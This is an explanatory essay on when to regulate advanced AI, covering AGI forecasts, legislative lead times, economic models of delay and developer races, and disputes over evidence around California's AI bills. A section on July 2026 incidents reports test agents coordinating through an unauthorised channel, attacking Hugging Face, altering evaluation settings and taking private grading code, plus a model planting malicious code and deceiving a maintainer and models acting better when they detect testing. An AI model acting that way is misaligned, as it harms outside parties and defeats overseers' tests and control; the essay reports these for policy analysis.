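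Todd's scoring suggests that the leaders' predictions needed only a modest discount, despite their vested interest. But some predictions deserve less trust than others. When Anthropic forecast powerful AI by early 2027, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the chance at around 6%. The same researcher also argued that society was badly underprepared for such systems.

### How long laws take

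The lead times of three recent measures range from years to days.

| Measure | Proposed | Enforceable | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | 21 April 2021 | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| California's SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Just under 1 year |
| US export controls on two Anthropic models | June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Days |

The EU needed three years and three months to bring the Act into force, on 1 August 2024. Legislators then chose a two-year delay so that companies and officials could prepare. Duties on developers of general-purpose models began halfway through the delay, in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026.

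Those powers started on time. The duties on high-risk uses such as hiring tools were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. This is a problem for people who would leave present harms to law because it can deal with them promptly.

California's figure makes the process look faster than it was, because SB 53 followed SB 1047, which the same senator, Scott Wiener, introduced in February 2024. Counting from then, California took nearly two years, including a veto. But Wiener added the main duties on large developers to SB 53 only in July 2025, less than six months before they took effect, so a legislature can move quickly once it has debated the issue.

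The American government moved faster still in June 2026. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were back on 1 July, which shows that officials can also drop such an order within weeks. Officials could act within days because they relied on powers they already had, so the case is little evidence of how quickly a government can make a new law.

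Lead times look shorter than they are here because all of these measures passed. A fair average would include the bills that never became law, whose lead time is in effect infinite. None of the bills in Congress that would impose general AI safety duties has become law so far.

### A bill introduced in January 2027

A law on advanced AI is late if AGI arrives before officials can enforce it. Suppose a legislature introduces a bill in January 2027. At California's pace, officials could enforce it from January 2028. At the EU's pace, that would take until about January 2030 without the phase-in period, or January 2032 with it.

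By Legg's estimate, the one-year law has a 65% chance of being late. A slower law is more likely to be late, though the estimate doesn't cover later years.

On the institute's panel, the chance of AGI by 2039 is roughly 80% × 25%, or 20%. Spread evenly over the 13 years from 2027 to 2039, that is about 1.5 percentage points a year. Anthony (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* In a snapshot from about the end of October 2025, they gave a 25% chance by October 2028 and 50% by June 2033. An even rise between those dates is a little over 5 points a year.

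| Forecast | Law takes one year | Law takes three years | Law takes five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, minimal AGI | 65% | At least 65% | At least 65% |
| Lifland and colleagues, AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% | At least 35–65% | At least 35–65% |
| Metaculus users, first general AI system | Under 25% | About 30% | About 40% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, AGI on sale at a limited cost | About 2% | About 5% | About 8% |

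Hassabis gives a window without probabilities. If AGI arrives between October 2028 and October 2029, a law that takes one year to make would be ready at least nine months before AGI, while one that takes three years would come at least three months too late. Legg's dates for full AGI run from 2030 to 2033 if minimal AGI arrives in 2027, so even the three-year law would be just about in time.

Estimates of the risk that a one-year law will be late range from 2% to 65%. A slower law is riskier on every forecast, but the benefit of hurrying varies. On the Metaculus figures, cutting the lead time from five years to one nearly halves the risk. On the panel's figures, the risk is small either way, and legislators could reasonably take the extra time to get the law right. On Legg's, a new statute will probably come after minimal AGI however fast legislators work, so a government that wanted to act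 beforehand would have to use powers it already has.

The bill might also fail. If it passes with probability *q*, and the chance of AGI arriving before the law is enforceable is *F*, the chance of having an enforceable law in time is

*q* × (1 − *F*)

If each law has an even chance of passing, the one-year law has a 0.5 × 0.35, or about 18%, chance of passing in time on Legg's figure. The five-year law has a 0.5 × 0.92, or 46%, chance on the panel's forecast. Someone who accepts the panel's dates should therefore worry much more about whether the bill passes than about when AGI arrives.

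The timing of AGI and the law can also affect each other. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. A law that slowed it, or even a credible prospect of one, would give legislators more time. Rapid progress may also frighten a legislature into moving faster than it ever has.

### When the danger arrives on a different date

AGI is a convenient deadline because forecasters study it, but it is not the event that a safety law is meant to prevent, and some of its effects will come later. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, while taking seriously the possibility of AI that improves itself. If this argument is right, a law on AI and employment could arrive a year or two after AGI and still be useful. A law on testing before release, if passed after AGI,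 could also protect people from later models, provided the first one hadn't already done irreversible damage.

Other dangers could come earlier. The panel's definition requires a system that customers can buy at a limited price, but a company might use a more expensive version internally for months before then. A system can also be dangerous without being general, for example if it is excellent at breaking into computers. Hacking was the skill that forecasters in Epoch AI's survey had most underestimated.

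### The incidents of July 2026

That month, AI agents under test acted against real outside systems several times. The largest incident was the break-in at Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI says that on 19 July five agents also ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

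In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to *Fortune*.

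These incidents turned some long-term concerns into present ones, but not all. In 2016, IEEE's committee put its advice on monitors and sealed test environments in a chapter about AGI and superintelligence. Ten years later, OpenAI's test environment failed to contain models that few people would call AGI, and an outside company was harmed. Agents that leave a test environment, coordinate with each other and deceive strangers are now a documented problem with identifiable victims. This problem meets the standard that would leave clear present harms to law.

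The incidents are weaker evidence of a permanent loss of control. The British test was run with internet access and without safeguards against hacking, and California accuses OpenAI of removing safeguards too, so ordinary users were not using the same systems. The damage was limited, and people regained control. A sceptic could reasonably call these serious security failures at careless organisations. But the conditions will recur, because companies have to test dangerous abilities before they release a model, often with some safeguards off.

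Whether law can be made before AGI arrives doesn't matter for this kind of danger. The EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August, just after the month when they might first have been useful. California sued OpenAI in November under laws that long predate the agents.

The incidents gave lawmakers a warning while the damage was still small, which might support Obama's hope that people will see AGI coming. But later warnings may be harder to interpret. When the British institute tried newer Claude models in the same scenario, the models attacked less often but more often wrote that they were being tested. So some of the improvement may be real, and some may come from models behaving better when they recognise a test.

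## How does uncertainty about the date change when to regulate?

Legislators who do not know when a danger will arrive face the Collingridge dilemma, which the British historian of science David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes the book: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once everyone can see the need, Collingridge added, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, says the need becomes clear late because a young technology is still changing, and its effects show only as people put it into products, sell them widely and build other things around them.

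Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it without much difficulty. This does not settle whether to legislate early, because an early law and the early release of a powerful model can both be hard to undo. A legislature still has to compare the harm of acting too soon with the harm of acting too late.

### When waiting is cheaper

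Suppose a law costs *K*, including the expense of enforcing it and the value of the useful work it holds back. The danger it is meant to prevent is real with probability *p*. A legislature that waits will find out whether the danger is real, and will pass the law only if it is. But a real danger has probability *q* of causing harm *H* before the legislature acts. For now, assume the law works perfectly, takes effect at once and costs the same whether it is passed early or late.

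Acting now costs *K*. Waiting costs *p*(*qH* + *K*) on average, because the legislature pays for the law, and people risk the harm, only if the danger is real. Waiting is therefore cheaper when

*pqH* < (1 − *p*)*K*

The left-hand side is the average harm from regulating late. The right-hand side is the option value of waiting, which is what the legislature gains by delaying a decision until it knows more. Here, the gain is avoiding the burden of a law against a danger that doesn't exist.

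If *K* = 1, *H* = 100 and *p* = 0.1, the left-hand side is 10*q* and the right-hand side is 0.9, so waiting has the lower expected loss when *q* is below 9%. When *q* is 2%, the expected loss is 0.3 from waiting and 1 from acting now. When *q* is 30%, the expected loss from waiting rises to 3.1.

Shorter timelines raise *q*. Suppose that the legislature would wait three years for evidence, and that a real danger is equally likely to strike in any of the next *N* years. Then *q*, the chance that a real danger strikes during the wait, is 3/*N*. If the danger is spread over 50 years, *q* is 6% and waiting is better. If it is spread over 20 years, *q* is 15% and the legislature should act now. The two choices are equally good at about 33 years. If the arrival of AGI were itself the harm, *q* would be about 5% on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel figures and about 16% on those of Metaculus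 users, so the two groups should disagree about waiting even if they agree about everything else.

Uncertainty about the date can itself favour acting. Suppose half of the experts think a real danger would strike within five years and the other half think it would strike within a hundred, with each year equally likely. The chance of harm during a three-year wait, *q*, is 60% on the first view and 3% on the second. The average is about 32%, so the legislature should act. If the legislature averaged the two horizons instead, it would plan for 52 years, put *q* at about 6% and wait. The Obama White House made a similar mistake in 2016, when it planned around AGI being decades away although its own range of estimates began in 2030.

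Two people with the same timeline can reach opposite conclusions about when to regulate if they disagree about *p*, *H* or the cost of the law. If *p* is 1% instead of 10%, waiting is better unless *q* is above 99%. If *H* is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold for *q* falls from 9% to 0.9%. The threshold also falls to 0.9% if *H* stays at 100 but the law costs a tenth as much, as might be the case for a duty to disclose test results compared with a limit on training. Nobody can measure *p* or *H* well enough to say which person is right.

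### If the early law is a bad one

People who would leave AGI to professional ethics for now worry that an early law will regulate the wrong things or remain in force after it has stopped being useful. The example can include both problems.

Suppose an early law has only an even chance of being the right one. If it is wrong, it gives no protection, and the legislature has to replace it once the danger becomes clear. It is then in the same position as a legislature that waited, except that it has already spent *K*. If *w* is the chance that the early law is right, acting now is cheaper only when

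*K* < *pw*(*qH* + *K*)

With *w* at one half, *q* has to be above 19%.

A law that is hard to repeal keeps costing money after people learn that the danger was never real. If this adds 2 to its cost, waiting is cheaper as long as *q* is below 27%. An expiry date instead lowers the threshold, to 4.5% if it saves half the cost of an unnecessary law.

The legislature may also wait and still not learn whether the danger is real. Suppose it has only an even chance of finding out, and passes the law if it is still unsure. This halves its chance of avoiding an unnecessary law, and the threshold again falls to 4.5%.

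| Change to the example | Waiting is cheaper if *q* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| The early law has an even chance of being wrong | 19% |
| The early law cannot be repealed, and costs 2 more if there is no danger | 27% |
| The early law expires, saving half its cost if there is no danger | 4.5% |
| Waiting has an even chance of settling nothing | 4.5% |

The objections to early law are therefore serious. They raise the threshold for acting, but a legislature that puts *q* at 30% should still act, even with a 50% chance that the law will be useless. Supporters of waiting also need a reason to expect that waiting will produce an answer. That is harder to give if newer models behave better partly because they detect when they are being tested.

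*Metis AI* (2026) summarises two standard works in economics on irreversible decisions with uncertain results. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that, for such decisions, there is extra value in keeping the ability to choose differently later. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) compared making an irreversible commitment to using up a financial option, and concluded that the expected benefit must be well above the cost before anyone should commit.

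People often use this reasoning against early regulation, but it applies equally to early development. A company cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, whereas a government can usually amend a statute, however slowly. The textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives a similar result for climate policy. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and a risk of sudden, irreversible change favour early action.

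### A race between developers

Unlike in the two-period example, AI developers partly determine when the danger arrives, and they may go faster because they fear losing to a rival. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models such a race.

In its basic version, two teams compete to dominate a field through AI. In each round, a team either follows safety precautions, at a cost of *c*, or skips them, which costs nothing and makes it *s* times as fast. A team finishes in *W* rounds if it always follows them and *W*/*s* rounds if it always skips them. In every round, the teams also share an income *b* from their current products, in proportion to their speed. The first team to finish wins a prize *B*, and teams that finish together split it.

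A team that always skips precautions has a probability *r* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. In each round, somebody may also discover that it is skipping them, and the team then earns nothing from its products that round.

Some teams are always safe and others are always unsafe. A third kind, the conditionally safe team, starts with precautions and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. Teams tend to imitate those that do better, so successful strategies spread through a population of 100 teams.

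The length of the race determines how much the prize is worth per round, *B*/*W*, compared with the income *b*. In one example, *B* is 10,000 and *b* is 4. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, and current income hardly matters. If it takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and the teams care mostly about current income.

In a short race, each team's average payoff per round is roughly as follows.

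| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | *B*/2*W* | 0 |
| Team is unsafe | (1 − *r*)*sB*/*W* | (1 − *r*)*sB*/2*W* |

Two safe teams each get *B*/2*W*, while two unsafe teams each get (1 − *r*)*sB*/2*W*. Safety is better for the pair when 1 is greater than (1 − *r*)*s*, which means

*r* > 1 − 1/*s*

If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, this bound is 1 − 1/1.5, or 0.33.

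Safe conduct may still fail to spread. Consider a team that thinks its rival is as likely to be safe as unsafe. It adds up each row of the table and picks the larger total. The safe row comes to *B*/2*W*, and the unsafe row to 3(1 − *r*)*sB*/2*W*. Safety wins only if 1 is greater than 3*s*(1 − *r*), which means

*r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

With the same speed gain, this bound is 1 − 1/4.5, or 0.78.

When the risk of disaster is between 0.33 and 0.78, the teams would all do better if everyone were safe, but each has an incentive to be unsafe. A short race needs a law only in this range. Above 0.78, the risk is high enough that teams take precautions without a law. Below 0.33, Han and colleagues conclude that speed is worth the risk and that a law would do harm. With five teams instead of two, the upper bound rises to 0.94, because one careless team is enough to win the race. Similarly, a larger pool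 of engineers helps a company that needs only one who is willing to do dangerous work.

### Long races and codes of conduct

In a long race the prize hardly matters, so a team gains less by rushing. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, the formulas imply that if nobody checks on the teams, conditionally safe teams spread whenever the risk of disaster is above 25%. If somebody discovers unsafe work half the time, even teams that always work safely will spread, whatever the risk of disaster.

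This result supports the case for professional codes. A conditionally safe team is careful as long as its rivals are, and Strümke and colleagues hope a code will create that kind of expectation among engineers. If AGI is a long way off, companies might keep to such a norm without a statute. But the model's result depends heavily on careless teams being found out. A code has no inspectors, and AI companies keep much of their research secret, so carelessness could be hard to detect.

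Han and colleagues find that teams can be too cautious in long races. With no monitoring and the same numbers, teams do better when all play safe than when all take risks only if the chance of disaster is above 50%. Between 25% and 50%, conditionally safe teams spread even though all teams would earn more if they all took risks, and Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking.

To use these results, a regulator only needs to know whether the race is short or long, not the exact date. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, uses AGI as the example of something that would probably take a very long time, so it would have counted as a long race. Many company leaders now expect AGI within a few years. Their companies also earn a great deal from current models, so *b* is not small, but they may behave as if the race were short if they believe the final prize is far larger.

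The same article adds that even someone who knows the length of the race needs to estimate the risk and the gain from speed, and usually lacks the data early on. Han suggests letting companies choose whether to join a binding safety agreement, and punishing only those that join and then break it. In the simulations, this led to good outcomes without over-regulation. The proposal resembles SB 53's rule that a large developer must follow its own framework, but SB 53 does not let large developers opt out of having one.

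### Whose losses count?

The model measures welfare as the average payoff of the teams. It doesn't count customers, bystanders or future generations, so a disaster that killed a million people would lower measured welfare only through the careless team's losses. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster destroys some or all of the rival's gains too. That version still counted only the teams, and both bounds for the short race stayed the same.

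It is easy to add outsiders to the short race. Suppose each disaster also costs the public *m* times what the team stood to win. Universal safety is then better for society when

*r* > (1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *m*)

With *s* at 1.5 and *m* at 10, this lower bound falls from 33% to 3%. If *m* is 1,000, it is about 0.03%. The upper bound stays at 78% because it depends only on what the teams stand to lose. Counting outsiders therefore greatly widens the range in which a law would help and nearly eliminates the range in which it would do harm. It also weakens the case for encouraging risk in long races.

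The imitation process fits recommendation systems and hiring tools better than it fits AGI. Companies that build such tools run many similar races and can copy what worked. A few companies would run the race to AGI once, and those that survived a disaster might have no later race in which to apply the lesson. Han and colleagues acknowledge other limits, such as keeping the number of rounds fixed even if accidents make the public distrust AI, and treating AGI as the result of a single race when it may need solutions to several separate problems.

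### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In the race model, everyone knows how risky it is to skip precautions. Several economists have studied the opposite case, in which people have to find out whether a technology is harmful.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have harmful uses, in which case some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. If a disaster is coming, it has a constant chance of arriving at any moment, so each year without one lowers people's belief that it will come. For example, if people start out believing there is a 10% chance that a disaster is coming, and it would arrive at a rate of 0.2 a year, their belief should fall to about 4% after five years without one.

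Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up once it is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Private companies adopt it too fast because they bear only part of the damage. If a regulator can't set a different tax for each sector, it may help to keep the technology out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk has fallen.

More surprisingly, a technology that improves faster should usually be adopted more slowly, if the damage it could do is large and grows with its abilities. Faster improvement makes a later disaster worse, and it also makes the distant future so valuable that little is lost by a short delay in comparison. This counts against the common argument that AI is too promising to hold back.

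Years without incidents are weaker evidence of safety for long-term AI risk than for a technology whose faults show up at a steady rate. An AI system that behaves well until it is able to do otherwise would also produce years without incidents, and people would relax at the wrong time.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one assumption and gets nearly the opposite advice. Here people learn about harm only by using the technology, and wider use teaches them more. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a year of full use brings benefits of 1, and does damage of 4 if the technology is harmful, while next year counts for 90% as much as this year. If nobody learned anything, full use would be worthwhile only if the probability of harm, *μ*, was below 25%. But a year of full use also shows whether the technology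 is harmful, and society can then stop. The value of trying it is

(1 − 4*μ*) + 0.9(1 − *μ*)

This is positive as long as *μ* is below about 39%. Even a fairly pessimistic society should therefore adopt the technology, because it would learn enough to justify the risk.

The result depends on society being able to stop using the technology. If it can never reduce its use, immediate full adoption is best only when *μ* is below about 15%. Above that, society should start with partial use or none. Gans is also mainly concerned with harms that have precedents, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. Releasing a product, watching it and correcting it is often sensible for these harms, but much less so for loss of control, because a society that has lost control of a system cannot decide to stop using it.

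*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and can't reverse its decision. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it gains more than society does if the technology is good, or suffers less if the technology is bad. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company knows or wants.

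They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best possible worst-case guarantee. The limit caps how far the technology may go by each date and changes as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would go if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The company may stay below the cap even when reaching it looks best today, because bad news could arrive later and it could not undo what it had done. Since the company is more eager than society to go ahead, society is at least as well off when the company holds back as it would be if the regulator set the pace itself. An adaptive limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to enforce later, so companies have reason to take it seriously.

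*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the two economists, recommended a tax on risky research and a fixed quota on experiments, much like the "sandboxes" in which regulators let companies test new financial products. The newer result fits advanced AI better because it lets the limit rise or fall with the evidence. It still requires a measure of how far the technology has gone, and OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how to measure even the ability to predict text. The regulator must also be able to change the limit quickly, which a legislature could allow by giving an agency that power in advance, but not by passing a new statute each time.

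### When delay multiplies the harm

The two-period example assumes that a law passed later is as useful as one passed earlier, unless the harm has already happened. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, think this assumption is often wrong. They argue that AI is a complex system, like a financial market or a power grid, in which many parts interact and a small failure in one place can spread to others.

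In such a system, delay often multiplies the cost of a problem, while early precautions often add a steady amount. Suppose a problem would cost $1 million to fix today, and the cost doubles every three months as the fault spreads. Fixing it would cost $16 million after a year and $256 million after two. Precautions costing $1 million every three months would total $4 million after a year and $8 million after two. Kolt and colleagues compare this with a pandemic, in which closing a border does most good before anyone knows how serious the disease is. The case for strong measures may therefore weaken as the evidence improves, because by then the measures no longer work.

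In the two-period example, suppose *q* is only 2%, but a law passed after waiting has a 10% chance of coming too late to contain a danger that has not yet struck. The chance of harm is then 2% plus 10% of the remaining 98%, or about 12%. That is above the 9% threshold, so the legislature should act now even though the danger is unlikely to strike while it waits.

The argument is strongest for a model that many other systems depend on, or for agents that can copy themselves between computers. It is weaker for a model in a closed environment, as Kolt and colleagues accept. The harm from regulating early can also multiply, because research builds on earlier research, and a rule that delays a useful discovery may delay all the later work that depends on it. No harm doubles forever, so anyone who uses this argument has to say how far the harm could spread.

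Kolt and colleagues would rather governments start with broad standards than detailed rules. A regulator could then tighten the standards as it learns more. For instance, it might require extra safeguards after the first worrying results from a test, without waiting for the full study. Like Koh and Sanguanmoo, they would have the law settle early who may act and leave many decisions about what to do until later.

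### A risk ceiling and a deadline

Slowing AI development helps only if somebody uses the extra time well, and Gan (2026) asks how well they would have to use it in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The model covers a "takeoff" period that begins with an AI able to automate software engineering and ends with one that surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. During this period, a developer divides its computing power among making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. In the model, catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control.

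The regulator wants to promise that the danger will not exceed a certain level in any month. It also wants to promise that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival cannot catch up. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

In a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan combines these figures with the group's judgment of how far regulation could cut the risk, and with some assumptions of his own, to produce a central value for the productivity of safety research. He says the numbers are judgments, not estimates.

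The hazard in a given month is the rate at which catastrophe occurs if it has not happened already. Monthly hazards add up, and a total of *h* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − *e*^(−*h*). Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling of 0.0492. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to bring it down to the ceiling.

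If all computing power went to safety and research were as productive as the central value, each halving would take about 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the usual 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If safety research is less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as the central value, it would take more than 30 months, and no rule can satisfy both promises.

This bound is generous because it leaves no computing power for developing the AI model. Gan therefore also tests a policy that could produce one. The developer works only on safety for the first 12 months, then follows its original development path a year late. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so capability research that would have taken half of the developer's computing power takes only an eighth after the delay, and the rest can go to safety.

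Both promises hold under this policy if productivity is at least 69% of the central value. At that level the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed benchmark. Customers lose about 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of it in the first two years. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the central value, customers lose only 4.1% under a less restrictive version of the policy, and the chance of catastrophe is again 8%. Better evidence about safety research would therefore reduce what customers lose from regulation.

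Delay without useful research can make things worse, because people spend longer living with dangerous models. If safety research achieved nothing, setting minimum shares of computing power for safety and for customers would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Extra time also becomes less useful as the takeoff goes on. About three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, and by month 16 an ordinary pause adds more risk than it removes. If a legislature started work on a bill when the takeoff began and took a year to finish it, the law would be ready about a month before the hazard passed the ceiling, but the year available for learning would have passed.

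The 75% figure is much higher than most estimates. Gan notes that one group of forecasters put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover at 25% by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. A lower figure does not change the 0.57 bound if the ceiling falls in proportion. Other assumptions matter more. If half of what researchers learn from early models is useless for later ones, the 12-month policy needs productivity above the central value. The model also assumes that developers obey the rule and that inspectors can tell safety research from capability research, which is hard.

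*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, models developers who choose their own speed. Three competing companies finish the takeoff in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. The chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race and about 4% under the rule. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way. The White House Accord does not slow the race in this model, because it audits safety without limiting speed. These results rest on the same judgments. As in the model by Han and colleagues, losses to people outside the companies do not count, but even without them the companies would benefit from a common rule that none of them has reason to follow alone.

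### What a month of delay teaches

None of these models requires a legislature to know when AGI will arrive. The date matters relative to other things, such as how long it takes to learn about a danger, how much companies earn before the race ends, or how quickly safety research progresses. In the models of harm and learning, irreversible harm also strengthens the case for restraint before the evidence is complete. Developers who choose the speed and bear only part of the losses tend to go too fast, which is a reason to doubt that a voluntary code will be enough when the prize is large and close.

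The papers' recommendations differ mainly because they make different assumptions about what people learn during a delay. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the danger becomes clear with time alone, so society should hold back and watch. Gans assumes that people learn nothing without using the technology, so holding back wastes time unless the harm would be permanent. Kolt and colleagues expect much of the evidence to arrive after the best moment to act. In Gan's model, a month of delay is worth only as much as the safety research done in it. In the race model, the teams already know the risk, so the recommendation depends instead on how large that risk is and whose losses count.

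This assumption about learning matters more when timelines are shorter. A legislature with thirty years can learn slowly and still act in time, but one with three needs to know fairly soon whether a year of waiting would bring any useful evidence. If it waits without paying anyone to look for that evidence, it accepts the risk of delay for very little in return.

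## Can a law be written before the danger is well understood?

The companies building future AI hold much of the evidence that a legislature would want about it, and they decide what to publish. A legislature may be unable to get this evidence without first passing a law that requires companies to disclose it.

### The dispute over evidence

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen colleagues published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence for the risks behind it. They also proposed research on marginal risk, meaning how much danger AI adds to what people can already do with a search engine and a textbook.

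Others have made similar demands. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep the existing rules until someone understood AI's marginal risks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton wrote in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the probability of AGI risk are not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre, argued similarly against rules on AI discrimination, saying there had been no "massive evidence" of a problem. A high standard of evidence can therefore also delay laws on present harms, which people who want law to start with those harms tend to overlook.

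Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell collect and answer these statements in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that the existing evidence is biased and that requiring too high a standard of evidence makes better evidence harder to get. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the fault but never published a report on its cause.

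Selective publication can mislead even when every published result is true. Suppose a company runs 100 safety tests and half of the results are worrying. If it publishes 45 of the 50 reassuring results and 15 of the 50 worrying ones, outsiders see 60 results, of which only a quarter are worrying.

Some dangers also produce no evidence until it is too late. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986. The nine safe flights were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because even with a 10% chance of disaster on each flight, a shuttle would survive nine in a row 39% of the time (0.9^9).

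Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. They point out that five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article had ties to AI companies that it did not disclose. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't make the article's argument wrong. The historical comparison is also imperfect, because by 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the industry was denying it. Scientists have no comparable evidence that AI will escape human control, and honest experts disagree about how likely it is.

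One worry is that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, universities, public bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did. This counts against the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone. But the researchers counted citations and did not test whether the cited work was sound. Companies could also influence regulators indirectly, by funding or shaping the research that universities cite.

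Bommasani has since founded a research organisation with Kapoor and Narayanan. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test regularly whether it can, to get early warning. But they think the pace at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than the pace of technical progress will. They want society to become more resilient, and treat making models safe as only one of several defences.

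Resilience has an advantage when nobody knows which danger is real. A hospital that can restore its computers within an hour is better off whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government or an AI agent, so a legislature needs less evidence before funding that ability. This answers Casper and colleagues fairly well for dangers that a society can recover from, but much less well for a permanent loss of control.

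Both sides also want more evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that reducing uncertainty should be a goal of policy. They and Casper's group disagree more about how much to rely on law. An independent organisation can test a publicly available model, but it can't see how a company is using unreleased models to speed up research unless the company gives it access.

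### What the veto of SB 1047 stopped

California's SB 1047 became the main test of the argument about evidence. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

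Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, and several colleagues wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and said that California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. He also objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost, because he thought smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He agreed with the bill's sponsor that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

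Casper and colleagues argue that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive limits, but is a reason to pass process regulation sooner. They compare substantive limits to banning a food ingredient, and process regulation to requiring packets to list their ingredients. By this reasoning, Lofgren's objection was reasonable when applied to SB 1047's limit on releasing models, but poor when applied to the plans, audits and incident reports, which would have shown whether she was right. The veto stopped these requirements along with the release limit.

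Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025 with Bommasani as one of its lead writers, recommended disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53, enacted that September, included duties of this kind but left out SB 1047's limit on release, shutdown requirement and annual audit. Bommasani, who had been among those asking for a high standard of evidence, had thus helped make the case for duties that produce such evidence. California got those duties about a year later than it would have under SB 1047.

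### Duties that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 things a government could do to learn more. Most would require developers to document what they do. The measures include registering large models, reporting on internal and independent risk assessments, and describing how to shut a system down. As of February 2025, the European Union had adopted 14 of the 15 at least in part. The United States had adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety.

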